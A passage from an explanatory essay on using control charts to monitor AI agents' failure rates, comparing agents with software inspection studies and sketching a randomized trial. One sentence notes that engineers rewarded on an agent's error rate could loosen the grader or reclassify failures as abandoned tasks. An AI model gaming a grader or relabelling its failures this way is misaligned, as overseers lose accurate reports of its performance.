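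The critics had no comparison either. Raczynski expected to find hundreds of published successes but found only a few, and these generally did not show anyone detecting a cause and removing it for good. Weller's report is a partial counterexample, since he identified two causes, but he used them to decide how far to trust his data and did not show that later inspections improved. The choice of what to chart was also unsettled. Advice on suitable measures was so scattered that Brito and Barcellos systematically surveyed the literature in *Measures Suitable for SPC*.

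The evidence therefore supports the claim that control charts can, with little effort, find real causes of variation in a narrow, repeated part of software work. It is not known whether the charts made the software better.

### Agents compared with software teams

Developing an agent is design work, like any other programming. Running it is closer to production, because the same system handles similar requests hundreds of times a day. Raczynski found nothing to chart in the production stage of ordinary software, but an agent's runs vary, unlike copies of a program, so they can be charted.

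| | Software team | Agent in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 30 inspections on one of Bull's projects | 200 runs a day |
| Records | Time spent, code size, defects found | The whole transcript, if the team keeps it |
| Repeating a task | The inspectors remember the code | The team can reset the agent and rerun it |
| Work between disturbances | About 10 reviews at Infosys | 2,800 runs, if the agent changes every two weeks |

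The biggest advantage of agents is that they can repeat a task. Weller could not have the same three people prepare fully and inspect the code again, because they already knew its defects. An agent without memory of the earlier run can inspect the same code as if for the first time. A fixed test set also removes Raczynski's problem with the two programs, because the difficulty of each task stays the same from one night to the next.

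Having more data helps with mixed tasks, though less than it first appears. If the agent in the running example splits its 200 daily runs equally among ten types of request, each type has 20 runs and fewer than two failures a day. Weekly points would contain a workable 140 runs each, but a baseline of 25 points would take almost six months, and few agents stay the same for that long. A service with 10,000 runs a day has enough data for ten separate daily charts, while the example agent has enough for perhaps two or three.

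A company might replace an agent's model, prompt and several tools in less time than a software team took to revise its inspection checklist. But a chart's usefulness depends on how many results accumulate between changes, not how much time passes. Ten reviews at Infosys would have found about 83 defects, whereas two weeks of the agent's work produce about 224 failures. That is enough to place the centre line fairly well, though 14 days are too few to measure accurately how much results vary from day to day.

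The changes are also more abrupt. When a provider replaces a model, every run changes at once, which can make the baseline obsolete in a day, whereas a team that loses an experienced inspector carries on much as before.

People can also distort the data when they know they are being measured. Inspectors who know that their manager charts preparation time might report more of it than they spent. Logging an agent's runs automatically avoids that problem, but if the engineers who maintain the agent earn bonuses based on its error rate, they could still lower the reported rate by loosening the grader or reclassifying awkward failures as abandoned tasks.

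Companies with many agents could also run the comparison missing from the software record. A company with twenty agents could choose ten at random, give their engineers control charts, and rely on complaints and ordinary monitoring for the other ten. It would log failures for all twenty and later work out how long each fault had lasted. If charts halved the average duration, and every fault within a group had the same constant daily chance of discovery, the company would need about 33 faults in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. At four faults a year per agent, that would take about ten months. It would take longer if the agents shared a model, since one change by the provider could cause the same fault in all twenty.
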